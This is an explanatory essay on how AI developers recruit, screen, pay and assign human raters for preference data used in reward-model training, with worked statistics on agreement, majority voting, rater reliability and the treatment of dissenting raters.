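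### OpenAI's summaries

The labelling company Scale AI supplied the raters for OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). OpenAI's researchers sent the company instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but the raters' judgments often differed from their own. The raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they also gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, and this made the trained models worse.

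For the study *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. It paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. New raters first did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

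OpenAI's dataset of Reddit post summaries has 64,832 comparisons. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. This overlap let OpenAI measure how often raters agreed without having every comparison rated twice. If a rater answers 150 shared questions and agrees with the others on 73 percent, the standard error is under 4 percentage points. With 20 shared questions it would be about 10 points, which is too large to tell an average rater from a poor one.

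Raters agreed with researchers on an estimated 73 percent of the training comparisons, weighted by how much work each rater did. The rate ranged from about 65 percent for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the best raters on the easiest. On one set of summaries that many researchers had judged, the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time and with the raters 77 percent of the time. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95 percent when they discussed the comparisons first. Some of the disagreement therefore came from different readings of the task, although discussion can also lead people to adopt a colleague's mistake.

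OpenAI fired the lowest-performing raters during the project, but removing the labels of raters with poor agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. One likely reason is that a weak rater's labels still contain some information. If agreement equals accuracy, then under the earlier rule that a label is worth (2p − 1)² of a perfect one, a label from a rater with 65 percent agreement is worth about 0.09 and one from a rater with 73 percent agreement about 0.21. Paying a better rater for the next label is therefore still worthwhile, although deleting a weak label that the developer has already paid for saves no money.

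Stiennon and colleagues also accounted for raters who express the same preference with different strength. Raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each rater, the researchers found the confidence level above which the rater's choices agreed with the researchers' own 80 percent of the time. They used only labels above this level to choose between reward models, but they trained on the less confident labels too, because leaving them out made the reward model worse.

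The researchers also checked whether preferences shifted over time, as new raters joined and experienced ones changed their standards. Most batches included comparisons between the same early model's summaries and summaries written by people. Since these sources stayed the same, an increase in how often raters favoured one of them would have suggested a change in the raters. The preference rate remained roughly constant. However, this check measures the group as a whole, so opposite changes in two raters could cancel out.

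### What a third label adds

Suppose each rater is right 73 percent of the time and makes errors independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

```
p³ + 3p²(1 − p)  =  0.389 + 0.432  =  0.82      for p = 0.73
```

The developer can get the same labels with fewer ratings by asking two raters first and adding a third only if they disagree. When the first two agree, a third vote can't change the majority. Two raters disagree with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39 percent, so each comparison needs an average of 2.39 ratings instead of three. For 10,000 comparisons, that saves about 6,000 ratings.

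This shortcut suits majority labels but not soft ones. It records two matching votes as unanimous, even though a third rater might have dissented. If 73 percent of people prefer output X, the shortcut's soft labels average 76 percent. A developer who wants to know how opinion is split should collect all three votes or correct for the early stopping.

In the summarisation data, using the most common of three labels instead of a single label raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, about half the gain that the formula predicts. Raters making the same mistakes could explain the smaller gain, but so could noise in the researchers' own judgments. If every comparison had a right answer and everyone, including the researchers, independently found it 83 percent of the time, any two people would agree on 72 percent of comparisons. A majority of three would be right 92 percent of the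 time but would agree with a single researcher on only 78 percent of comparisons.

At the other extreme, 44 percent of comparisons might be obvious and the rest coin flips. Two people would again agree 72 percent of the time, but a majority of three would agree with a researcher no more often than one rater does. The observed 77 percent is much closer to the first case, though it comes only from comparisons that enough raters labeled, and neither case allows for tastes that raters and researchers share. Still, the figures show why a 73 percent agreement rate does not mean that 73 percent of labels are accurate.

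OpenAI nevertheless collected one label for most comparisons, to get through more of them.

### Rankings in InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, OpenAI again relied mostly on one contractor for each prompt, but collected more comparisons per prompt by having the contractor rank four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of K outputs implies a comparison for each of the K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs, so four outputs give six comparisons and nine give 36. The roughly 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

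These comparisons depend on one another. If a contractor ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking contains at most about as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers, about half the number of comparisons (36). If the contractor misreads the best of four outputs and ranks it last, that one mistake also makes three of the six comparisons wrong.

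The dependence caused trouble in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Each output appeared in up to eight comparisons, so the model met the same text again and again. The researchers instead kept all comparisons from one prompt together and averaged their losses:

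```
loss for one prompt  =  − average over its K(K − 1)/2 pairs of
                          log( probability the model gives to the contractor's choice )
```

The averaging gives a prompt with nine outputs the same weight as one with four, instead of six times as much. The method also solved the overfitting and lets the computer score each output only once, reusing the score in every comparison.

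OpenAI's screening test for contractors measured, among other things, how well they agreed with researchers' rankings and how they handled sensitive content. Those hired agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, which came from the same suppliers but had not taken the test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. OpenAI did not use this group's labels for training. Screened raters therefore don't necessarily agree with one another more often than unscreened ones, but this doesn't prove that screening fails, because the test covered more than agreement.

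The second group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training group did. In another test, OpenAI divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy, and the choices of the group left out with 69.6 percent accuracy. So replacing some contractors with similar people would probably have changed the results only a little. The test can't show how well the models would predict the choices of people OpenAI would not have hired.

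OpenAI limited the influence of individual customers by taking no more than 200 prompts from each user account. The paper describes no similar limit on how much one contractor could label.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Raters largely created their own tasks for Anthropic's 2022 dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Each worker therefore judged the answers to their own messages, and nobody had to match raters with prompts. Anthropic checked the quality of workers' writing but did little to filter them by agreement. Its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

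A small group of prolific workers supplied most of the data. The effect of such concentration can be expressed as an effective number of raters, equal to 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the work. Suppose 20 of 100 workers do 80 percent of the comparisons and the other 80 do the rest:

```
1 / (20 × 0.04² + 80 × 0.0025²)  =  1 / 0.0325  ≈  31
```

These 100 people average out differences in taste only about as well as 31 people who share the work equally. In Anthropic's design, the same people also chose the subjects, so a prolific worker's interests shape the prompts as well as the labels.

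Concentration also has a benefit, since a worker who has judged thousands of replies knows the task well.

### Nvidia's repeated ratings

Nvidia chose repeated labels for its public HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Scale AI recruited about 1,000 raters in the United States. Candidates did trial assignments that included a check of their English, then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. The final dataset contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, and raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities.

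At least three people rated each response independently. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, Nvidia added raters, up to a total of five. Each response had 3.41 raters on average, so if Nvidia always added two at a time, about a fifth of the responses needed extra raters. Adding raters only for disputed responses is the same idea as calling a third rater to break a tie, but Nvidia started with three raters instead of two.

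Nvidia combined the ratings by keeping the three that agreed most closely, averaging them and rounding to the nearest whole number. This works well if the discarded ratings were made carelessly. Suppose five people score a response 4, 4, 3, 4 and 0, and the last one misread the question. The average of all five scores is 3, while the average of the three closest is 4.

But the rule can also hide a real split among raters. If the scores are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, the three closest are 3, 4 and 4, so the label is again 4, although the average of all five is 2.4. Two raters thought the response was poor, perhaps because they noticed an error, but the label doesn't reflect their view. Agreement among the remaining scores is also bound to look high, because the rule keeps the scores that are closest together. Measuring how much raters disagreed requires the ratings from before the selection.

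*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to more than 40,000 pairs, including questions about science and programming and prompts in languages other than English. At least three raters compare the two responses in each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and the overall label again combines up to three similar judgments. Nvidia publishes the selected judgments individually, along with the raters' reasons, so users can build soft labels, but these labels don't reflect the judgments that the selection removed.

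### A small team with AI help

The AI company Skywork used a much smaller team. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Some of the researchers joined in without pay to speed up the work.

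Human labels made up only a small part of the final 26 million pairs. They served mainly to test the reward model and as examples for language models, which labelled far more pairs. The team allocated this labelling adaptively over eight rounds. In each round, they tested the current reward model on human-labelled pairs and retrieved similar pairs from a large unverified pool. They retrieved eight for each pair the model got wrong. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was, with four at 60 percent confidence and one at 90 percent. Language models, rather than human raters, then labelled the retrieved pairs, using the closest human-labelled pairs as examples.

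The human annotators could use search engines and language models, though they had to make the final decision themselves. To test whether this help mattered, the team had the same annotators work on three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks:

| What annotators used | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
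| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Plus search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets alone could produce differences of up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided labelling may be noise. The gain with full help is too large to explain this way. For factual questions and code, giving one rater a tool to check the answer may therefore improve a label more than adding a second rater who can't check it either.

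In a second comparison, Liu, Zeng and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs by several methods and measured agreement with the original labels. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched 81 percent of the labels, while language models guided by people and by retrieved examples matched 93 percent. This result appears to favour AI help even more than the first comparison, but it is harder to interpret because the original annotators had also used AI tools, which gave methods using them an advantage.

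The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where annotators couldn't decide which output was better. This saves money on pairs that a second annotator would probably label differently. It also removes close calls, so a reward model trained on the remaining pairs has less chance to learn when people would disagree.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. Their average scores on seven benchmarks included:

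| Training data | All seven benchmarks | Human votes from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (100,000) | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness and attack data | 44.8 | 41.9 |

The differences should not be attributed to the number of raters per pair. HelpSteer3 did much better than HelpSteer2 with a similar rating scheme, so its size and wider range of subjects probably mattered. Anthropic's data in this test concern harmful requests, for which a refusal can be the preferred answer, while most of the benchmarks test other things. The last column suggests that it also matters whose preferences the model has to predict. Votes from Chatbot Arena visitors, usually one per pair, were the best of all 39 training sets for predicting other visitors' votes.

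### Users who rate their own conversations

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. OpenAI decides when to ask, but users choose the prompts and decide whether to answer. They often know the subject better than a hired rater, and they know what they wanted. But OpenAI can't insert questions with known answers or ask for the same judgment twice without disrupting the conversation.

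Cai and Li's method estimates how attentive each user is from the user's choices between two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, calculates each user's probable attentiveness, revises the guess and repeats. The developer then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive enough.

Suppose half the users are fully attentive and choose the stronger model 70 percent of the time, while the other half click at random. After 20 choices, the probability that a user is attentive would be:

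| Choices for the stronger model | Probability that the user is attentive |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 15% |
| 12 of 20 | 49% |
| 14 of 20 | 84% |

If the developer keeps users whose probability of being attentive is above one half, the filter keeps 77 percent of the attentive users and 13 percent of the random ones. This greatly raises the share of attentive users, but it biases the remaining choices toward the stronger model. The attentive users who pass chose the stronger model in 74 percent of their comparisons, compared with 70 percent for all attentive users, because the filter removes those who happened to choose the weaker model more often. The bias shrinks as users make more choices. A developer could avoid it by judging attentiveness on one part of a user's choices and training on the rest.

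### What the developers report

| Dataset | Raters | Labels per comparison | Screening | Removal of raters or labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | About 80 | Usually 1 | Paid training; speed and agreement | Lowest performers fired |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 40 | Mostly 1 | Test, including agreement | Not stated |
| Anthropic 2022 | Crowdworkers, a few doing most of the work | 1 | Checks of writing | Little filtering |
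| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | 3 to 5 ratings per response | English, course and test | Outlying scores dropped |
| HelpSteer3 | Contractors | At least 3 | Not compared here | Outlying judgments dropped |
| Skywork (Liu, Zeng and colleagues) | Fewer than 20 | Not stated | Trained annotators | Undecidable pairs discarded |
| Users (Cai and Li) | Users of a chatbot | 1 | None | Labels from inattentive users filtered out |

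Little is known about how developers assign comparisons to hired raters. OpenAI's website for the summarisation project could give different raters different sets of comparisons, but Stiennon and colleagues don't explain how they divided the comparisons. They say they chose which models' summaries to compare without a systematic plan, based on what seemed best at the time.

The descriptions also omit turnover rates and any account of unfinished work. When each comparison needs only one label, an abandoned comparison leaves no visible gap in the data, because another rater can label it or the developer can leave it out. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published data whether raters tend to abandon the hard comparisons, as in the earlier example of the fact-checkers. They could check this if developers published an anonymous rater number and a time for each label, along with a list of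 declined and abandoned tasks.

### Checking raters and paying for care

With only one label for most comparisons, a developer needs some other way to find careless raters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two. An expert can judge some of the same pairs, or the rater can receive some pairs twice without being told. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The expected agreement is then:

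```
with an expert's choice             (1 + c × η) / 2
with the rater's own first choice   (1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2
```

Here c is high when the pairs are clear and the expert shares the rater's preferences. A careful rater who judges the same pair twice gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2.

Checking raters against an expert is inefficient when preferences are close. Suppose that in every pair, 70 percent of people prefer one response, and that the expert and a careful rater each independently choose it with 70 percent probability. Then c is 0.16. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of pairs and guesses at random on the rest agrees 56.4 percent of the time. By a standard calculation, telling these two raters apart with a 5 percent chance of error either way takes about 10,000 checks.

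Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, on three of four real datasets, even an ideal expert who knew exactly what share of people preferred each response would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, so the expert would be doing much of the labelling. On the fourth dataset, an earlier one from Skywork, far fewer checks were enough because most of the preferences were clear.

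Repeated pairs are better at distinguishing raters if careful raters stick to their choices. With δ = 0.1, the rater who is always careful repeats 95 percent of their choices and the other rater repeats 86 percent, so about 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart. Those pairs take up a similar share of a week's work to OpenAI's shared pool.

The advantage depends heavily on δ, which Liu, Wang and colleagues expect to be small. When the ten participants in the earlier three-day test repeated comparisons, they made the same choice only 68 percent of the time. If all of them had been careful, δ would be 0.64, and telling the two raters apart would take about 1,900 repeats. Before setting a threshold, developers should therefore measure how consistently careful raters judge the developers' own pairs. Repeating only clear comparisons would reduce the problem but would show less about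 how carefully the rater judges difficult ones.

Either measure can determine pay. A bonus scheme adds a fixed sum if, say, 90 of 100 repeated labels match, while a linear scheme adds a small amount for each match. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much the company loses under each scheme compared with being able to observe care directly. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for linear pay, a rate that no other kind of contract improves on. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.3 with the bonus and 4 with linear pay.

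The bonus does worse because it rewards extra care mainly near the threshold. A rater comfortably above it gains almost nothing by being more careful. A rater just above it may lose the whole bonus through bad luck, and people who dislike that risk will want higher pay. Under linear pay, one unlucky mismatch costs only a little.

These results come from a model in which a single number represents how careful a rater is and raters respond to pay exactly as predicted. Real raters might also try to remember their earlier answers, or adopt a simple rule that is easy to repeat. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response would earn full pay unless the program swaps the two responses when it shows them again, and a rater who always picks the longer response would earn full pay even with the swap.

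## Choosing the rater as well as the comparison

A developer who knows how reliable each rater is can decide who judges which pair, as well as whom to dismiss or how much to pay. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair of outputs and the rater together to learn as much as possible from each label. Another method, Minority Reports, cancels ratings by people who would probably disagree with the majority. Both methods can reduce the number of ratings needed, but they compare every rater with one common standard, so people with unusual values can look unreliable and receive less work.

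### A sharpness for each rater

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, all raters respond to a gap in quality in the same way. Liu and colleagues give each rater a sharpness β, which multiplies the gap:

```
probability that the rater prefers X to Y  =  1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d = X's score minus Y's score
```

A rater with β = 0 guesses. When X's score is higher by 1, a rater with β = 2 prefers X 88 percent of the time, while one with β = 0.5 prefers it only 62 percent of the time. Each rater has a separate β for each topic, so the same person can be accurate on law and much less accurate on music. The underlying scores are the same for everyone.

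One label carries β²p(1 − p) of information about the gap, where p is the probability that the rater prefers X. As in the choice of pairs, p(1 − p) is small when the answer is predictable. The factor β² appears because a sharp rater's choices respond more strongly to a change in the gap.

| Gap between outputs | β = 2: prefers the better output | Information | β = 0.5: prefers the better output | Information |
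|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.063 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 62% | 0.059 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.010 | 82% | 0.037 |

When two outputs are nearly equal, the sharper rater's label is 16 times as informative as the less sharp rater's. At a gap of 3, the less sharp rater's label is nearly four times as informative. The sharper rater almost always picks the better output at that gap and would do the same at a gap of 4. The less sharp rater would pick it 82 percent of the time at a gap of 3 and 88 percent at a gap of 4, so that rater's choices are better evidence of the gap's size. The two raters are equally informative at a gap of about 2.2. For any gap, the most informative rater is one who would choose the better output about 92 percent of the time.

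This reversal applies to estimating the size of the gap. A developer who only wants to know which output is better should always ask the sharper rater. At a gap of 3, that rater is wrong about once in 400 comparisons, while the other is wrong nearly one time in five. Liu and colleagues prove that the sharpest rater is not always the most informative, and they take this as a reason to include non-lawyers when comparing answers to legal questions. The proof doesn't fully support this, because the other raters in the model contribute a useful amount of noise rather than a different point of view.

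The developer also has to know β accurately. If a rater prefers X 82 percent of the time, βd is 1.5, so the gap d is 3 if β is 0.5 but 2.5 if β is 0.6.

### The determinant rule

A reward model has to learn much more than one gap. Liu and colleagues treat an output's score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the text. A comparison gives information only about the features on which the two outputs differ. The method adds up this information in a matrix:

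```
M  =  sum over all labels of  β²p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

where z = features of X minus features of Y
```

The determinant of M grows as the range of plausible weights shrinks. A D-optimal design maximizes this determinant.

Suppose outputs differ only in accuracy and tone, and the labels so far carry 10 units of information about accuracy and 1 about tone. If no label concerns both, the determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. A new label with 1 unit of information about accuracy would raise it to 11 × 1 = 11, while one with half a unit about tone would raise it to 10 × 1.5 = 15. The second label is better under the rule because so little is known about tone.

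The full method works as follows:

1. Fit the reward model to a starting set of labels from varied topics and raters.
2. For every available pair and every rater, calculate what the determinant would be with that rater's label added.
3. Send the pair with the highest result to the rater who produced it.
4. Refit the reward model with the new label and return to step 2.

For any one pair, this means choosing the rater with the highest β²p(1 − p). Close pairs therefore go to sharp raters, and pairs with a wide gap can go to less sharp ones.

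Liu and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible determinant as the number of labels grows. This determinant is at least as high as the one reached by choosing only pairs or only raters. The proof assumes fixed features, known values of β and a single set of weights for all raters.

Refitting after every label is slow. In a simulation, choosing 50 labels at a time cut the computing time from about 1,000 seconds to 28 and made the weights only slightly less accurate. Because the program scores each label in a batch as if it were the only addition, a batch can contain several pairs that provide nearly the same information.

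### Tests with artificial and real raters

The simulation had 20 raters, five topics and 10,000 candidate pairs, from which each method chose 1,000 labels. A second test used PRISM. The researchers converted participants' scores into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the participants into 14 groups and let each method choose up to 5,000 labels. They then had each reward model pick the best of two to four responses to a question and looked up the score people had given that response.

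| What the method chose | Simulation: average error in the weights | PRISM: average score of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and rater | 1.25 | 69.7 |
| Pair only | 1.48 | 68.4 |
| Rater only | 2.16 | 69.3 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 |

Choosing both the rater and the pair did best in each test. In the simulation, most of the improvement came from choosing pairs, but on PRISM, choosing only pairs did slightly worse than choosing at random. Choosing both beat random choice on PRISM by one point when the program chose 50 labels at a time and by half a point when it chose 100. The errors in the simulation are large, since setting all the weights to zero would have done at least as well on this measure. The comparison between methods is still useful because estimated weights can rank outputs correctly even if they are all too large by the same factor.

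The method chose among groups of real PRISM participants, not individuals. Only one participant judged each conversation, so each conversation has a recorded label from only one of the 14 groups. Liu and colleagues don't explain where the label came from when the method chose another group. They estimated each group's sharpness from existing preference data, which a new project would have to collect first. They also assumed that all groups were equally sharp on one of the 22 topics.

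Three language models served as the raters for two other preference datasets, one from Anthropic and one from a project called UltraFeedback. Choosing both the pair and the rater again gave the most accurate reward model. None of these tests collected new judgments from people the method had selected, so the method's value in a working project is still unknown.

### Cancelling ratings that are likely to be in the minority

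In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) keep the original allocation but cancel some ratings before anyone does them. They worked with a labelling company whose workers answered questions about street photographs, such as whether an object was a human being. The main dataset has about a million answers to 196,446 questions, with five to twelve per question. Only 4.2 percent of the answers were minority reports, which are answers that differed from the majority or were marked "can't solve".

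A statistical model predicts this outcome from the ambiguity of the image, the worker's record and the type of question. The researchers replayed the company's past assignments in order and kept everything from the first 36 hours. After that, they cancelled an assignment if it met three conditions:

- the model already had data on both the worker and the question
- the question had at least three yes-or-no votes, with less than 20 percent of them in the minority
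- the predicted chance of a minority report was above a chosen threshold.

With the model refitted every hour, this cancelled 35 percent of the ratings and saved about 92 hours of work, while more than 99.9 percent of the majority labels stayed the same. In an earlier version of the paper, a more aggressive setting cancelled 60 percent of the ratings and preserved over 96 percent of the labels.

Much of the 35 percent saving may not require any prediction about workers. With three, four or five votes, the 20 percent limit requires the votes to be unanimous. Most questions had exactly five planned ratings, and once three agree, the last two can't change the majority. If errors were independent, the first three votes would match on 88 percent of questions, and stopping there would save about 35 percent of the ratings, regardless of who the next worker was. Liao and colleagues found that cancelling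 ratings at random did worse than their method at every level of savings, but they didn't compare their method with stopping whenever the first three votes match.

This difference affects how much work each worker loses. At the 35 percent setting, 68 of 87 workers lost some assignments, including nine who lost more than half, and the other 19 lost none. Stopping as soon as the majority is certain would instead spread the losses over whichever workers happened to be next.

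Preference projects have less to gain from either method. Many collect only one label per pair, so they have no repeats to cancel. Where they do collect repeats, those repeats are less redundant. A majority of three raters who are each right 95.8 percent of the time is right on 99.5 percent of questions, but when raters are right 73 percent of the time, going from five votes to three lowers accuracy from 87 to 82 percent.

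Cancelling ratings predicted to disagree with the majority also distorts soft labels. If seven of ten raters prefer X and the program cancels the other three ratings, the label changes from 0.7 to 1. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that answers outside the majority can contain useful information, but they measure quality by agreement with the original majority, so their results don't reflect the loss of that information.

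### Routing between people and AI judges

A developer can treat an AI judge, a language model that compares outputs, as another rater with a very low price. The D-optimal rule already chose among language models in the Anthropic and UltraFeedback tests. Adding people to the pool of raters would make it a routing rule, which assigns each comparison to a person or an AI judge. The rule would also have to account for price, because the original version treats all labels as costing the same.

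A simpler rule sends people only the comparisons on which the AI judge is unsure. Suppose the judge is right on 90 percent of 7,000 clear pairs and 60 percent of 3,000 unclear ones, while people are right on 75 percent of both:

| Who judges | Correct labels | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge only | 81% | 0 |
| People only | 75% | 10,000 |
| AI judge on clear pairs, people on unclear ones | 85.5% | 3,000 |

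This works only if the AI judge's confidence identifies the pairs on which it is likely to be wrong. If the judge confidently favours long answers even when they are worse, for example, those errors never reach a person. Sending a random sample of the confident judgments to people would reveal the problem. Querying the same judge again would probably repeat the error, and the D-optimal rule would overestimate the value of the judge's labels by treating them as independent.

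Besides accuracy and price, it may matter in some comparisons that a person made the choice. Whether it does depends on why the developer wanted human judgments.

### Disagreement as error or as information

Like message passing, these methods can undervalue a careful rater who prefers brief answers when most raters prefer detailed ones. If the rater agrees with the common scores on only half of the pairs, regardless of the gap in scores, the best-fitting β is zero. The rater's labels then count as uninformative, so the D-optimal rule never selects the rater. A program that cancels likely minority reports would also tend to cancel this rater's work, leaving fewer new labels that could correct the program's prediction.

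Filters meant to remove careless raters can also remove genuine ones. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), which examines how such filters distort the distribution of labels, notes that genuine raters can resemble spammers, for instance when they fail an attention check for an innocent reason.

Whether it is wrong to give dissenting raters less work depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they supply evidence about facts or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne works out how to select raters and combine their labels under each model, and the allocations in the last column of this table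 follow from those criteria.

| Raters' role | Coyne's example | Is it wrong to treat disagreement as error? | Suitable allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | No, if it is disagreement with the designers | More work for raters who best predict the designers' choices |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Only when the minority knows better | Experts on the topic, tested on questions with known answers |
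| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Yes | A representative sample, with no cancelling of likely dissent |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | Yes | A random, representative group in which nobody loses work for dissenting |

InstructGPT mostly follows the extension model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, so it was consistent to favour contractors who agreed with them. Under this model, raters should be judged by how well they agree with the designers. Minority Reports instead uses agreement with other raters, which can penalise the only person who understood the instructions.

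For factual questions, the majority can be wrong when only a few people check the facts. Coyne adds that people exposed to a particular harm may recognise it when others don't. A separate β for each topic suits these cases, provided the developer estimates it from known answers rather than from agreement with the crowd.

If the goal is to find out what a community thinks, excluding raters who are likely to dissent leaves out part of the answer. Under the authority model, it also removes the reason for accepting the result. Coyne argues that a single rater has no authority over the designers, but a randomly chosen, representative group might. The group is no longer representative once a program removes members for how they would vote. AI judges raise the same difficulty, though a representative group could write the principles and leave a language model to apply them.

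A single comparison can involve several of these roles. Two answers about a medicine may differ in both dose and tone, and one overall preference doesn't show which difference determined the rater's choice. Coyne therefore recommends collecting a separate judgment on each quality. Pharmacists could then check the dose, while a representative sample judges whether the answer is offensive. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each quality counts.

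### Modelling reliability and values separately

A possible reply to the objection is that the single standard is at fault and a better statistical model could replace it. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that estimates raters' competence but allows the right answer to differ between groups. In simulations with a majority and a minority group, ordinary models became less accurate about the minority's answers as the groups disagreed on more items, but stayed accurate about the majority's. NUTMEG recovered both groups' answers, even with varying amounts of careless labelling.

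Scoring raters against their own group's answers can distinguish a careful minority rater from a careless majority rater. Suppose two groups have different answers on 30 percent of the items, and a careful minority rater gives their own group's answer 90 percent of the time. This rater agrees with the majority's answer on 66 percent of all items (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), the same score as a careless majority rater who gives the majority's answer 66 percent of the time. Scored against their own groups' answers, the minority rater gets 90 percent and the majority rater gets 66 percent.

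The allocation has to provide enough labels from each group to learn that group's answers. If a fifth of the raters belong to the minority and each output gets five random ratings, a minority rater shares an output with another minority rater only 59 percent of the time. That falls to 36 percent with three ratings and zero with one. A developer could reserve two of the five ratings for the minority and then weight the votes so that the minority still counts for a fifth of the final label.

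The same idea would change which raters the D-optimal rule selects. With separate weights for each group, the rule would favour the group whose preferences the labels carry the least information about. If the labels carry 80 units of information about the majority's preferences and 20 about the minority's, one more unit raises the determinant by 1.25 percent for the majority and 5 percent for the minority. Minority raters would then get more than their proportional share of the work.

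However, estimating separate weights for each group takes many more labels. The reward model in the PRISM test had 3,072 weights, estimated from at most 5,000 labels. Fourteen separate sets would contain 43,008 weights, so the groups would have to share most of them.

The developer also has to know which groups matter. NUTMEG takes the groups as given and leaves unobserved ones to future work. A rater can have an unusual taste that no demographic category predicts. Showing raters the same pair twice helps here because it compares each rater only with themselves. If errors are independent, the careful minority rater in the example would repeat 82 percent of their choices and the careless majority rater 55 percent. Real preferences are less stable than that, as the three-day test showed, so a low repeat rate is weak evidence of carelessness.

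Neither approach can distinguish different values from a shared mistake. A group that consistently prefers the wrong medication dose would look just as reliable as one that consistently prefers brief answers. An expert can identify the correct dose, but the developer has to decide whose preferences about length the model should follow.
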